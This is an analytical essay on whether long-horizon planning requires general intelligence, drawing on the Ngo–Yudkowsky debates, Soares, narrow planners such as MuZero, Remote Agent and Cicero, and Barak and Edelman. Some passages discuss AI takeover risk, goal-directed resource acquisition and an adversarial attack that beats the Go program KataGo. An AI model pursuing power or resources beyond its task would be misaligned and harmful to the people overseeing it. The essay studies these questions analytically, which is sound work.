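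Partial overlap also helps less as plans get longer. Suppose a plan has twenty independent sub-tasks that must all succeed. A planner that manages each one 95% of the time in its own field completes the whole plan about 36% of the time. If it manages each one 80% of the time in a new field, that falls to about 1%, so it almost always fails there even though most of its skill has carried over. Repairing mistakes would raise both figures, but repairs also require knowledge of the field. Planners can therefore remain confined to their own fields even when sub-tasks overlap a great deal, and a list of common sub-tasks is weaker evidence than measurements of transfer.

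Ngo doubted that the relevant abilities come together. He said that being a chief executive takes memory, motivation and coherence over long periods, much more than mathematics does. He imagined an AI trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It might reason very well and still forget what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long. If so, a system could be quite general and still fail at the clinic, which counts against the identity claim but not against the requirement claim.

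Ngo wrote in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that programs had mastered chess, Go and protein folding with much less generality than people had expected them to need. He expected the same of theorem-proving, programming and many other white-collar jobs.

Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, reconstructed a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth that defended Yudkowsky's side. It used the example of curing cancer, arguing that most plans that would really work involve acquiring resources and steering events towards the goal. Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other goals, ranging from beating a chess grandmaster, through founding a billion-dollar company, to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, so its defenders have to say where on the list it starts to work.

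One commenter suggested that the goal has to be both hard and entangled with the real world. Ngo asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. They were discussing which AI systems would be dangerous, but the argument about generality has the same gap. The clinic is far more entangled with the world than chess is, and far easier than curing cancer, and it is unclear which side of the line it falls on. Ngo's list also included the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. An AI proof of it would not settle the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky had already said his view allowed for one.

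### Whether the ability is all-or-nothing

Thane Ruthenis, another writer on LessWrong, argued in 2023 that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. This view is modeled on *Turing-completeness*. A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. If a system falls even slightly short of this, there are computations it can never do, so it doesn't count as almost universal.

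Ruthenis thought that a universally capable mind must be able to build a model of any new environment, including an abstract one, and must have a planning algorithm that can use any such model as soon as it exists. In this view, general intelligence is the planning algorithm. For example, someone who has forgotten everything about tic-tac-toe can read the rules, think for an hour, and then easily beat an opponent who moves at random. They may play some practice games in their head, but they can see from the rules alone that the centre square is a good one to take.

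This view comes closest to the identity claim, but it equates general intelligence only with planning that can start from a description, without any practice. A clinic planner with the records of ten thousand earlier openings might never need that ability. Ruthenis said something similar about language models, arguing that they have absorbed so many ready-made methods that it is very hard to find a task for which they lack one. Such a system could presumably carry out long plans in familiar domains without being generally intelligent.

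Several commenters doubted that there was a threshold. One pointed out that ordinary computers passed the extremely low bar for Turing-completeness decades ago, and that programmers have since combined them with planning algorithms in many ways without a sudden leap. This commenter thought most progress comes from gradually accumulating better concepts and methods.

Another commenter offered a different mathematical comparison, the series a + ar + ar² + …, which sums to a/(1 − r) when r is between 0 and 1. The sum is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1. An ability that grew like this would seem to appear suddenly even though its cause had increased smoothly. A sudden jump in what planners can do would therefore be weak evidence for an all-or-nothing ability.

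The threshold is also difficult to test. Ruthenis allowed that a newly formed general planner might be so weak that older habits still produced nearly all of the system's behaviour, and outsiders would struggle to tell that the planner was there. In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis was surer than ever that large language models would not scale to AGI. Today's best-known long-running agents use such models. Anyone who agrees with Ruthenis must either accept that fairly long tasks don't require general intelligence or explain why these agents' tasks were not long or open-ended enough to count.

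### Obstacles as the common sub-task

Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 debates, made a related argument that doesn't need a list of sub-tasks. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he held that being good at long tasks and having wants are "more-or-less the same fact". He meant wants in a behaviourist sense, with no claim about feelings. A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. By this definition, a chess program that wins however its opponent plays wants checkmate.

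In the open world, surprises keep disrupting plans. Soares concluded that a successful long-horizon planner will probably be a "robust generalist wrench-remover", which notices what has gone wrong, understands it, and gets back to pursuing its target. Every long plan includes the sub-task of dealing with surprises, and the planner can't choose what they will be. This answers the problem of leases and treaties better than pointing out that both involve negotiation. Soares's conclusion also fits the earlier calculation, in which a planner that repaired most of its oversights was much more likely to finish a long plan.

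But Soares assumed that the obstacles are varied enough to need a generalist, whereas a specialist could learn to remove the familiar ones. He called his point almost tautological and supported it mainly with the example of human evolution, which is little evidence of how varied the obstacles are in any one line of work.

Some commenters thought a system could plan without wanting anything. It might be very good at answering "What should I do next to get X, given what has gone wrong?" without pursuing X or any other goal. This is a reasonable objection to Soares, but it doesn't support the view that planning can be narrow. A system that could answer that question for any X could plan for any goal, which would make it a strong candidate for general intelligence whether or not it wanted anything.

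The comments also showed that long tasks differ in how many surprises they involve. Soares had given the example of writing a long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. An author can do this by first deciding what will happen and then planting hints, and doesn't face surprises such as interference from a landlord. Completing such a task may take years and still be little evidence of whether the writer could open a clinic.

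### Grading generality by time

Ngo made duration part of a definition. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed calling a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. The system itself may take more or less time. He gave examples for six values of *t*:

| Time given to the experts | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
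| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognizing objects |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, developing new apps |
| 1 month | Founding a start-up, becoming proficient in a new field |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

Ngo stopped at a year because he thought people could almost always divide longer projects into shorter ones. One reader objected that in mathematics, finding the right way to divide the problem is often the hard part.

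The definition requires breadth because it covers "most cognitive tasks." A system that opens clinics in nine months is a nine-month AGI only if it also beats experts at most other nine-month jobs. The framework therefore can't be evidence that a system capable of long plans will also be general.

Ngo did assume, though, that AI will master tasks of about the same length at about the same time. A commenter disagreed, citing the month or two they had spent on the early design of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Summarizing a 10,000-page book might also take a person a month, but the commenter thought AI would manage that much sooner than the lidar work, because designing the lidar involved building up a set of concepts that nobody had written about. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but still expected it to master them closer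 together than people would otherwise think.

In his forecasts for the end of 2025, he also distinguished making a plan from carrying it out. He expected AI to beat any individual human at writing effective plans across a wide range of fields, but he expected the best humans to still be better at pursuing a plan robustly over several days. He didn't think written plans were worth much, because the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and try again.

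### The claim that long-horizon agents are already AGI

In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital wrote in *2026: This is AGI* that long-horizon agents "are functionally AGI". They defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which in their view takes knowledge, reasoning and the ability to keep trying until something works. They thought coding agents had acquired this last ability only in the preceding weeks.

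In the main example, a company founder asks an agent to find someone to lead relations with software developers. The agent searches LinkedIn, finds that job titles don't show who is good at the work, and looks for conference talks on YouTube instead. It then checks which speakers have a real following on Twitter and which have been posting less lately, which could mean they are unhappy in their jobs. After 31 minutes it has one candidate and a draft email.

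The agent changes course sensibly when a search fails, which is the sort of thing Soares had in mind. But 31 minutes is a short horizon, and the story ends before the candidate has replied or taken the job. Every step is also part of recruiting. The essay also lists agents that readers can supposedly "hire", most of which do one kind of job, such as legal work, recruiting or testing computer security. Taken at face value, the list is better evidence for capable specialists than for general intelligence, although general-purpose models may handle much of their work.

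Grady and Huang have a commercial interest in the claim. Sequoia invests in technology start-ups, and the essay ends by urging founders to build and sell products based on long-horizon agents. They were open about this, writing "We are investors", and said they had no authority to give a technical definition. They also admitted that agents still lose context and sometimes confidently pursue the wrong course. Their forecast that by 2028 agents would work reliably on tasks that take a human expert a full day does not look too optimistic, since by late 2026 AI models were already often finishing software tasks of that length.

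Such a loose definition makes the claim nearly true by stipulation. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) argued in *The term AGI is almost useless* that the term had stopped being useful as early as 2022. ChatGPT, released that November, was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a way that earlier AI systems were not. It was also very poor at carrying out long plans, so at least one sort of generality arrived well before long-horizon agents.

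## The case that planning skill can be confined to one domain

Since long before ChatGPT, programs have planned well in single domains while being useless elsewhere. People who think planning can be narrow argue from how these programs work. If the machinery that produces good plans contains nothing that would help with other tasks, then a long plan need not be a sign of general intelligence. The strength of this evidence depends on how close such programs have come to operating in the open world and how much work people did for them beforehand.

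### What a confined planner consists of

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025), in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, write the basic form of a planning problem as a list of six things:

⟨S, s₀, S_G, A, f, c⟩

S is a finite set of states, s₀ is the initial state, and S_G is the set of goal states. A is the set of actions, f gives the state that each action leads to, and c gives the cost of each action. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a state in S_G.

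In a phone's route planner, the states are road junctions, the actions are the stretches of road leading out of each junction, and the costs are driving times. A search method called A* keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest g + h, where g is the time the route has taken so far and h is an estimate of the time remaining. If one partial route has taken two hours with an estimated three to go, and another has taken one hour with an estimated four and a half to go, A* extends the first because its total is 5 hours rather than 5.5. If h never overestimates, the first complete route that A* selects is the fastest one on the map. Such a program can plan a drive from Lisbon to Warsaw through thousands of junctions.

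This procedure doesn't produce competence outside the description. The route planner has no state for a driver who is too tired to continue and no action for taking the train, so it will never account for fatigue or suggest the train, however long it searches. A faster computer would only find good routes sooner. If a bridge closes and nobody updates the map, the program will keep sending drivers to it.

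The search method also works on problems other than roads. Researchers have built domain-independent planners, which can solve problems their programmers never saw, and the International Planning Competition has tested them on unfamiliar domains since 1998. But somebody first has to write out each problem in a formal language. Katz and colleagues note that producing an accurate and compact description is often the bottleneck, and that planning researchers generally leave out problems whose states and actions are ill-defined. Pollock had made a similar complaint, that the operator has to know in advance that the cat's weight matters. Geist (2017), in *(Automated) planning for tomorrow*, warned that if practical uses of automated planning kept stagnating while the theory advanced, they could hold back the rest of AI.

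### Board games, with and without the rules

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, starts with the rules of a game and no examples of good play. Its neural network takes a position and produces a set of promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses these to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network does alone. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the results of the search, which made the next search better, and repeated this over millions of games that the program played against itself.

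According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) within 24 hours. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it defeated, examined about 70 million. AlphaZero made up for the difference by judging well which positions to examine.

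*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, says AlphaZero was the first program to show that it is possible to be "general *and* strong", because a single design learned chess, shogi and Go. However, this generality belongs to the training method. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go. To get a program that plays another game, someone has to supply that game's rules and train again.

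AlphaZero's successor did without the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe MuZero, which learns its own world model in the form of three functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)
(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns what MuZero has observed so far into an internal state s⁰. Given an internal state and an action aᵏ, g predicts the immediate reward rᵏ and the next internal state. From any internal state, f predicts which moves are promising (pᵏ) and how well things will turn out (vᵏ). MuZero plans by repeatedly applying g to imagined actions, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari games.

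MuZero shows that people don't have to write the rule f themselves. But its internal states are trained only to predict rewards, promising moves and outcomes, so they don't have to match the real board or represent anything that doesn't affect the score. Its designers still chose the possible actions and supplied the score. For its main Atari results, MuZero also trained on 20 billion frames per game, which is about ten years of continuous play at the usual 60 frames a second. Someone planning a real clinic can't first spend ten years learning to open clinics by trial and error.

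This kind of skill has surprising gaps even inside a closed domain. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program built on AlphaZero's methods. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it did not play Go well in the ordinary sense. It lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounds the ring, which KataGo keeps rating as safe until it is too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

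A person who understands why surrounded stones die can apply the idea to a ring of stones, even without having seen one. The Go program KataGo had apparently learned something that matches this idea in nearly all positions that arise in normal play. KataGo is still a planner confined to one domain, and its defeats in games with such rings are some of the best evidence that great skill can come without general understanding. But they also weaken the case for relying on such planners for long projects, because a rare blind spot is more likely to matter in a plan with hundreds of steps.

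### Twenty thousand steps in Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Unlike chess players, they see only part of the map and act in real time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

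OpenAI Five learned to value distant rewards through a discount factor, a number slightly below one by which each further step of delay multiplies the value of a reward. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the number as

γ = 1 − 1/6300 ≈ 0.99984

A reward 6,300 steps away therefore counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Each step lasts four thirtieths of a second, so 6,300 steps take 14 minutes. The clinic plan has far fewer steps, but that doesn't seem to make it easier.

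It is less clear whether OpenAI Five planned at all than whether MuZero did, because OpenAI Five ran no search during play. Its trained network chose actions directly from its observations, which does not obviously involve working out consequences beforehand. But *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* found signs in the network's internal state of sub-goals that the team pursued only minutes later. The same question arises for MuZero, which still played Atari games well when its search was limited to one simulation. Training can apparently give a network some of the benefits of looking ahead even when it does little or no search during play.

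In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then played 7,257 public games over four days and won 99.4% of them, including the many that its opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 opposing teams won a total of 42 games. Chollet, who defines intelligence in terms of learning efficiency, gave these defeats more weight than the win rate suggests. The program had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

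OpenAI's engineers also had to simplify the game. They supported 17 of its 117 characters and wrote fixed rules for some decisions, including the order in which characters bought equipment. More than twenty times in ten months, they used a procedure they called "surgery" to adapt the trained network after the publisher changed the game's rules or they changed the program's inputs. The program kept learning after each surgery, but it could not have performed the surgery itself.

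### A spacecraft and a troop deployment

For several days in May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent planning software controlled parts of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft heading for an asteroid. Ground controllers normally sent long lists of timed commands, but they could give Remote Agent goals such as taking pictures for navigation and running the engine for up to twelve hours.

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how Remote Agent's three parts worked together. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, using constraints that engineers had written. For example, the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it, the engine needs 2,416 watts, and the camera must not take pictures while the engine is thrusting. Making a plan took 50 to 90 minutes. An executive program then broke each task into commands. A diagnostic program compared the sensor readings with its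 model's predictions and suggested repairs when they differed. If no repair worked, the executive put the spacecraft in a safe state and asked for a new plan.

This is a limited form of the recovery from surprises that Soares considered so important, and it worked on the faults the engineers had simulated. When a camera switch appeared to be stuck, Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera on. But *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) also reports surprises that nobody had simulated. On the second day, two parts of the executive each waited for the other to act, so the engine kept running when it should have stopped. This had never happened in thousands of runs on the ground. Controllers ended the run with about 70% of the test objectives met. The team found the cause that day and overnight designed a six-hour scenario that met the remaining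 objectives later in the week.

During the six-hour run, another piece of software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state, so Remote Agent's estimate of the spacecraft's state no longer matched its actual state. The engineers had not designed Remote Agent to handle that situation, but the mismatch happened to be harmless. An earlier problem arose because the planner's tests assumed that the spacecraft would never need more than 20 minutes to turn, when some turns could take over an hour. Both problems are small examples of the qualification problem in a setting with no landlords, competitors or weather. The reasoning programs were reusable, but according to Bernard and colleagues, each new mission would need its own model of the domain.

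The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) dealt with a messier task, moving American forces around the world. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) describes databases that listed what a military operation had to move and along which routes. Before DART, creating or changing one of these databases often took longer than the crisis it was for. Engineers built a working version in the autumn of 1990, and military planners used it that winter during the Gulf War. They could edit a database, run a simulation to see whether the available ships and aircraft could carry everything, change the plan, and try again. DART cut each round from what had often been days to minutes.

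Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites a US Department of Commerce report that concluded DART alone had paid back everything the US government had spent on AI research over thirty years. Even if that is right, it measures how useful DART was and is little evidence of what DART could do without people. Officers decided what to move and why, and whether the simulation's assumptions made sense. Berliner and colleagues wrote that other systems already performed all of DART's major functions in some form, and that the main limit on analysis had become the human planner's ability to use the new tools. DART is good evidence that a narrow program can do a large share of the work in an important long plan, but it did not carry out such a plan itself.

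### Negotiating with people inside a game

Meta's Cicero (2022), an AI that played the board game Diplomacy, challenges the argument from relevance. According to that argument, long plans need a model of other people, which seems to require a broad mind. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate privately before each turn and then all move at once, so nobody has to keep a promise.

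*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, a system that plays the game using a planner and a language model. The planner uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player will do. It then chooses moves for Cicero and desired moves for the player it is messaging, which together form an "intent". The language model turns the intent into a message, so an intent in which Italy helps Cicero into Bulgaria becomes a request for Italy's support. Several filters throw out messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would be a strategic mistake.

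The researchers trained the language model on internet text and then on conversations from about 40,000 human games. They entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league. It scored more than double the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Much of this success may have had little to do with negotiation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on two dozen games with Cicero and human players, totalling more than 200 player-hours. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans through strategy, but had difficulty with both deception and persuasion.

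Cicero could also manage with a very simple model of people, because everything it planned to ask for could be expressed as moves on the board. Its designers considered richer intents, such as messages with a particular tone, but these were harder to label in the training data and harder for the planner to choose. The clinic's landlord can promise a start date and mean it, then change his mind because his brother wants the premises for a bakery. Cicero's lists of orders to armies and fleets contain nothing like that. Cicero shows that a planner can use a model of people that works in only one setting, though its language model began with broad training on ordinary text.

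### Skill that data and built-in knowledge can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet gives a general reason not to infer intelligence from a program's skill at one task. When a person plays chess very well, observers can reasonably conclude that the person is intelligent, because the player had to learn the game with abilities that also work on other things. A program may have reached the same level because its designers built in the knowledge, as IBM's did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or gave it almost unlimited training data. Chollet describes both as ways to "buy" skill.

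Chollet's clearest example is a lookup table that stores situations and the right response to each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and uses its response. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well. But it could handle almost nothing unlike its examples, and adding more examples would not change that. He concluded that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X consists of learning a broad range of new tasks.

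Long-horizon planning may be just another skill that a system can have without general intelligence. But a lookup table of plans works only where someone can collect enough examples, which is difficult in the open world. Suppose the right way to open a clinic depended on 40 yes-or-no circumstances. They could combine in about 1.1 trillion ways, and ten thousand records would cover at most one combination in a hundred million. If most of the circumstances acted independently, far fewer records would be enough. If they interacted, the planner would need a way to handle combinations it had never seen. Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" mentions a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a neural network to learn to drive a car by imitation.

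Chollet's argument also assumes his own definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning skills. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all intelligence consists of. Someone who defines general intelligence by breadth could say that a system skilled at most cognitive tasks is generally intelligent, however it acquired those skills. Chollet's argument still matters under that definition, because skill built for one task doesn't extend to others.

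### Who closed the world

A defender of the requirement claim can accept all this and reply that none of these planners worked in the open world. NASA's engineers decided which facts about the spacecraft mattered, the inventors of Diplomacy and Go had fixed the legal moves, and surveyors had measured the roads. So people had solved the relevance problem before the programs started searching. On this view, people used general intelligence to do the hard part in every case, and the programs did the remaining calculation.

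This is a serious objection, and Chollet's own comparison supports it. He writes that a program that only encodes an engineer's solution is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof. He also proposes judging a system by how it handles situations new to both it and its developers. Remote Agent did badly by that standard when the engine's state was not confirmed.

People also had to keep updating the planner's restricted model of the world after it started work. OpenAI's engineers modified their program about every two weeks, Remote Agent needed a new scenario within days, and a route planner needs someone to report a closed bridge. Researchers now also train language models to write the formal descriptions that planning programs need. That would relieve the engineers, but it would give the difficult part to an unusually broad AI system, which is roughly what the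 claim that real-world planning requires general intelligence predicts.

The best reply is that institutions also simplify the world for human specialists. The licence office reduces a building to a floor plan and a form. A standard lease settles hundreds of questions that a landlord and tenant would otherwise have to consider, and an employer can check a professional register to see who is qualified to give injections. A pharmacist works with printed labels, fixed doses and rules about who may buy what. We still say that pharmacists work in the real world, even though other people organized so much of it for them. A planning program could use the same forms, registers and labels, and engineers wouldn't have to create them specially.

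This reply has some force. It implies that the amount of general intelligence a long plan requires depends on the surroundings as well as the goal, so the same clinic might need a much broader planner in a country with unclear rules and unreliable records. But institutions work partly because the people in them notice when a form doesn't fit the case. A pharmacist who sees a prescription for ten times the usual dose phones the doctor, even if the label is in order. The specialists in the comparison already have general intelligence to fall back on, so the comparison can't show that they could do their work without it.

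Counting how often someone outside the planner has to correct its description of the world would make the dispute more precise. A program that opened fifty clinics and needed one correction would be very close to the domain-confined planner that refutes the requirement claim. A program that needed a correction every week would be more like DART, a useful tool for people who understand the situation. None of the systems described here comes close to the first result on a plan as messy as opening a clinic.

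### Dividing up the clinic

A planner confined to one domain could still do much of the work. Nine months is about 39 weeks. If the licence takes 22 weeks, the charity has to apply by week 17, and the lease and floor plan have to be ready before then. If the office announces that licences now take 26 weeks, the planner moves the application deadline to week 13 and reschedules everything that depends on it. It can do this for several hundred tasks at once, more reliably than most people. But it can't find out that two of the office's staff are leaving and that licences will soon take longer, unless somebody has given it a way to represent that.

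| Part of the plan | What a confined planner could do | What it would need from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Order the tasks and find the latest safe date for each | Realistic estimates of how long each task takes |
| Licence | Fill in the form and check that every document is there | A decision about what to do if the building doesn't fit the form |
| Nurses | Draw up a rota that covers every shift | An idea of why good candidates are hesitating |
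| Vaccines | Order doses to match bookings and shelf life | A warning that the storage itself may fail |
| Premises | Compare rents, floor areas and start dates | A judgement about whether the landlord will keep his word |
| Refrigerator | Choose a model and schedule its delivery | The connection between the caretaker's habit and the socket |

The tasks in the middle column have clear states, actions and measures of success. Those in the right-hand column mostly involve working out what the description left out. They may take up only a small part of the nine months, but failing at any of them could ruin the plan. A program that did 95% of the tasks perfectly might save the charity a lot of money and still be unable to open a clinic by itself.

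In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that AI could become extremely capable while keeping jobs divided in this way. Advanced AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, instead of a single agent pursuing its own goals. Planning could be one of these services. Some programs would propose plans, others would criticize them, and people would choose. Because some services would develop new ones, the collection could eventually cover any task people wanted done.

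For the clinic, one service might handle the lease, another the licence and another the refrigerator. But the worst failure in the example arose from a connection between two of these jobs. The lease service would receive the message about the corridor lights, while the refrigerator service picked the socket, and neither would have both facts unless they passed everything to each other. The charity could employ a person to look for such connections or add a coordinating service, but that service would need to understand a little of everything the others did. In Drexler's model, the collection may therefore have general intelligence even if no single service does.

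Drexler also distinguished a bounded task from limited knowledge. A translation service does one job, but to do it well it may need to know about law, cooking and football. Likewise, a clinic-planning service might only plan clinics but know enough to do much else. It would be narrow because of its instructions, so it would not be the kind of domain-confined planner that would refute the requirement claim.

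## The case that long-run success depends little on planning power

Both sides of the argument so far disagree about how broad the planner has to be, but they have mostly assumed that good planning is a large part of why a project succeeds after months or years. Some computer scientists, political scientists and anthropologists doubt this assumption. They think that foresight in the open world stops being useful fairly soon, and that people who do well over long periods mostly act, look at what happened, and act again. If so, an observer could infer little about anyone's ability to plan from the clinic opening on time.

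### An AI chief executive and an AI adviser

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman wrote *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) in response to the fear that an AI with long-term goals could outmanoeuvre humanity. They call a goal short-term if it leads to something people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as maximizing a company's value over the next decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. The clinic falls in between, because its timescale is nine months rather than a decade and the charity can check the lease, the floor plan and the rota as each is ready.

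Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields, and that somebody may build an AI that can carry out long-term strategies. They doubt that it would be much better at this than people are. They imagine two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and one made up entirely of AI. The human's adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The executive can understand that reason and can track the firm's market share.

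To do much better than that, the AI chief executive would need strategies that nobody could explain so briefly. A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every reply, and the only full justification is an enormous tree of moves. A company board would have to follow a strategy like that on trust for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that a board would agree to this. They also doubt that the strategy would work, because companies face too many unpredictable events.

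They also argued from a limit of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. If the reward comes only at the end and every step might lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 2% risk at each step, a learner would get through 300 steps about once in 430 attempts. AlphaZero could return to any position and try another move, which isn't possible in a real town.

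Later evidence for this part of the essay is mixed. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. But software is easy to reset and test, so this progress also fits Barak and Edelman's forecast that AI would be most useful for work that people can check.

### How far ahead it pays to look

Their model for the limits of foresight is the weather. A detailed simulation of the atmosphere predicts tomorrow's weather much better than historical averages do, but it has no advantage for a particular day next month. The atmosphere is *chaotic*, which means that small errors in what a forecaster knows about the present grow exponentially. If an error starts at size ε₀ and grows at rate λ, it reaches the largest tolerable size Δ after a time

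T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε₀)

Much better information extends the forecast only a little, because the forecast's length grows with the logarithm of the information's precision. In Heninger's (2023) pinball example, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks within 12 bounces. Knowing the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

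Political forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they are made. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts over almost two decades. He and Dan Gardner later wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years ahead. Barak and Edelman cite Tetlock's advice to concentrate on moderately difficult questions, because a rule of thumb does nearly as well as careful analysis on easier ones and nothing beats guessing on the most unpredictable ones.

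However, a limit on prediction does not necessarily limit skill. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that Heninger's calculation doesn't include a player, so it can't show how well anyone could play. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that a player can do better by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. The clinic planner can similarly rent from a landlord with a ten-year record of keeping his word, which is easier than predicting what an unreliable one will do.

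*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that the argument from chaos would work equally well against human planners, yet people do manage to plan by finding regularities in the world. So the disagreement is about how many useful regularities people have missed, which chaos theory can't settle.

Foresight also stops being useful at different points in different systems, after a few seconds in pinball, about ten days in weather and perhaps five years in world politics. The plan for one clinic covers nine months, well within the five-year limit, so the argument applies better to the charity's strategy for the next decade than to that plan.

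### Test scores of Swedish executives

Barak and Edelman also argued that if success in leading companies and countries depended mainly on processing information well, leaders should come from the top 0.1% on tests of that ability. They took their figures from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which used the tests that the Swedish military gave to nearly all young men. Both scores below run from 1 to 9.

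| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 |

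Heads of large Swedish firms score well above average on the cognitive test but below doctors, who in Barak and Edelman's view make decisions with shorter horizons. Yet the firm heads earn about three times as much as the doctors. The scores rule out the idea that Swedish companies choose their leaders mainly for exceptional intelligence as measured by the test.

Barak and Edelman left out the leadership scores, on which the heads of large firms ranked highest. Psychologists gave these scores after interviewing men who had scored average or better on the cognitive test. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, they assessed perseverance, the ability to stay focused and the "ability to fulfill plans", along with traits such as sociability and tolerance of stress. Some of these traits seem closer to what the clinic requires than the cognitive test's problems on numbers, words, shapes and technical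 understanding. The data are therefore compatible with long-run success depending heavily on planning ability, if intelligence tests measure only part of that ability.

In *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same military tests and looked more closely at firm size. Their 2015 working paper reports that heads of small firms averaged 6.0 on the cognitive test, while heads of firms with more than 10 billion kronor in assets averaged 7.2, close to the doctors' 7.5. Scores rose with firm size, whereas Barak and Edelman's argument suggests that extra cognitive ability should matter less in the largest firms, where decisions involve more people and probably longer horizons. But larger firms pay more and can attract stronger candidates, so the pattern may partly reflect competition for jobs.

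The test scores also help predict who gets the job, but they don't measure how well that person does it. When Adams and colleagues predicted who became a chief executive, the interview score carried 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. One extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points. Height probably doesn't help with strategy, so a trait can help predict who gets the job without making them better at strategy.

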